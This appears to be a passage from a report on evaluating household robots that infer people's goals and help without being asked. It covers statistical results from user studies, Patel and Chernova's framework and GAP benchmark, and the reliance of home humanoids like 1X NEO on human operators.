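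There is stronger evidence that MindZero improves on the untrained model. Its average speedup was 19.7%, with a standard error (how much the average would vary between repeated trials) of 6.3 points. The true speedup is therefore probably between 7% and 32%, a wide range but clearly above zero.

NOPA's comparison with the simulated person is even less precise. Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between the speedup for real people and the speedup for the simulated person (*t*(9) = 0.87, *p* = 0.40). With only ten episodes, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 times the observed difference in the opposite direction to 3.6 times the observed difference in the same direction. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about as large as the standard deviation of the differences between episodes. The result rules out a very large drop in speedup with real people,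 but not a moderate one.

Watch-And-Help tested whether each helper scored differently with people than with Alice, and concluded that working with Alice is generally comparable to working with people. The *p*-values were 0.62 for the hybrid helper and 0.10 for the planning helper. The second is close enough to the significance threshold that the difference may be real. If so, the planning helper did better with people, because its test statistic has the same sign as that of the random-goal helper, which scored higher with people than with Alice. A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that the helper was more useful to people, because they took slightly fewer steps than Alice even when working alone, although that difference wasn't significant either.

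In a large sample, even a saving too small to matter can be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues could measure a difference of half a second with a standard error of about 0.04 seconds, so a much smaller saving would also have been significant.

### Mistakes that cost one click

Participants in all five trials sat at a screen and worked toward goals that someone else had set. Watch-And-Help's players saw the exact list of goal predicates and were told to finish as fast as possible. AssistanceZero's players saw a transparent blueprint laid over the game. Liu's participants could choose which task to do next, and the robot had to infer that choice. No participant could change the overall goal or want something the simulator couldn't represent.

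Mistakes are also easier to fix on a screen. If a helper puts a plate on the wrong table, the player can move it back with a few clicks, whereas a person in a real flat has to get up and carry it. Counting steps leaves out the time people spend wondering what the helper is doing. In Liu's trial, the timer even stopped while participants chose their next task. A confusing helper could therefore score well and still be tiresome to live with.

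Some researchers have tested physical robots with people in the same room, as in the feeding and gift-wrapping studies described earlier, but each involved only three or four possible goals.

Robin Lab's *All User Study Dialog Transcripts* records 18 trials, each with a different participant, in which a person and a physical robot shared a task by talking to each other. In one, the task was to open a package and pour its contents into a bowl. The robot brought the bowl and the package, then asked the person to open the package with the scissors on the coffee table. Participants could be as helpful or as indifferent as they liked, which is closer to home life than being told to hurry. The robot started fetching things before the person had said anything, so it had apparently been given the task in advance. The trials were about dividing the work, and the robot did not have to infer the person's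 goal.

### Robots that decide what needs doing

A framework from September 2026 makes this distinction explicit. Patel and Chernova sort robots into three levels according to what information they have:

| Level | Has the person's goal | Has the person's way of working |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Yes | Yes |
| Collaborative | Yes | No |
| Unprompted | No | No |

Liu's robot was collaborative in this sense, since it and the person shared the goal of finishing every task. NOPA and MindZero help without being asked, but only with the current task. Patel and Chernova also want robots to prepare for tasks that haven't begun, which a robot can't do if it infers goals only from current actions. For example, a robot might get out the coffee things because the person always has coffee at eight.

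They define the value of a robot as Δ*V* − Δ*C*, where Δ*V* is the change in the value of everything the person gets done, compared with the same period without the robot, and Δ*C* is the change in total effort. A robot can be useful by saving work or by freeing time for something that would otherwise not get done. If the person has to undo the robot's mistakes, Δ*C* goes up. Speedup measures only part of this value, because it is based on the person doing the same task with or without the robot.

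In their tests the person's goals stay fixed, so only effort counts. The robot moves objects around three simulated households, with several weeks of routines based on crowdsourced descriptions. When it moves something unexpectedly, a language model playing the person decides whether to accept the change, put the object back or take it somewhere else. A second, scripted person carries on with the routine and collects the object from wherever the robot left it.

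The table shows net actions saved as a share of the actions the person would have taken alone. Net actions saved are the actions the person could skip minus the extra ones needed to undo the robot's work. The offline score measures how well a method's predictions match recorded behaviour, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Robot | Offline score | Net saved, adapting person | Net saved, scripted person |
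|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | −159.9% | 20.3% |
| Language model alone | – | −174.5% | 19.5% |
| GAP, the paper's method | – | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Oracle | – | 44.4% | 51.3% |

STREAK had the better offline score of the two earlier methods, but it did very badly with the adapting person. Its figure of −159.9% means that the person performed about 2.6 times as many actions as they would have without a robot. Errors compounded because the robot put things in the wrong place, the person moved them back, and the robot then retrained on a record full of its own mistakes.

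GAP avoids much of this by grouping observed actions into goals and learning each goal's usual steps. It also learns which placements the person tends to accept, and temporarily avoids any they have just rejected. About a quarter of its actions with the adapting person prepared for a goal that had not yet begun. These were right 53% of the time, compared with 62% for help with a current goal. Even the oracle saved less than half of the adapting person's actions, partly because people often do several things in quick succession, which leaves the assistant no time to act first.

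The results also depend heavily on how the person is simulated. STREAK beats SLaTe-PRO when the simulated person follows a script, but loses by a very large margin when the person adapts. Patel and Chernova think the adapting person is more natural, but they tested no real people and no physical robot, and they say that user studies should check whether the language model is a fair substitute for a person. Such studies would be expensive, because a robot needs weeks in someone's home to learn their habits. Until they are done, GAP's 17.7% remains a prediction of how it would perform in real homes.

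### Home robots in late 2026

The humanoid robots that companies now offer for private homes have a more basic limitation, which is that they still rely on human operators. NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO was due to reach American homes at the end of the year and would not be fully autonomous at first. Human operators would steer it, which raises doubts about privacy. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

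Demonstration videos need similar care. 1X has shown NEO screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. But citing an interview in *Wired*, 钟 (2026) reported in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. According to the article, AI handles some of NEO's tasks and operators do the rest, so that 1X can get robots into homes early, collect data there and gradually make them more capable. 钟 considers NEO clearly behind a robot from the company Figure, which washed dishes autonomously in a demonstration earlier in the year.

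Robot makers often don't say whether the robot in a video is acting autonomously or being controlled by a person. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partially labeled, five had no label, and Token Runner did not check the one from 1X. The labels are the makers' own claims, so they are not independent evidence of what the robots did.

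Autonomy also differs from initiative. A robot that washes dishes by itself after its owner tells it to is still reactive in Patel and Chernova's terms. A remote operator might notice that the owner is setting the table and use the robot to bring the plates unasked, but then a human has inferred the goal. The reports about NEO therefore don't establish that it helps unasked, and they can't settle whether other home robots do. In a convincing demonstration, someone would start an ordinary task of their own choosing, with no instruction to the robot and no operator, and researchers would measure whether that person finished sooner than they would have alone.
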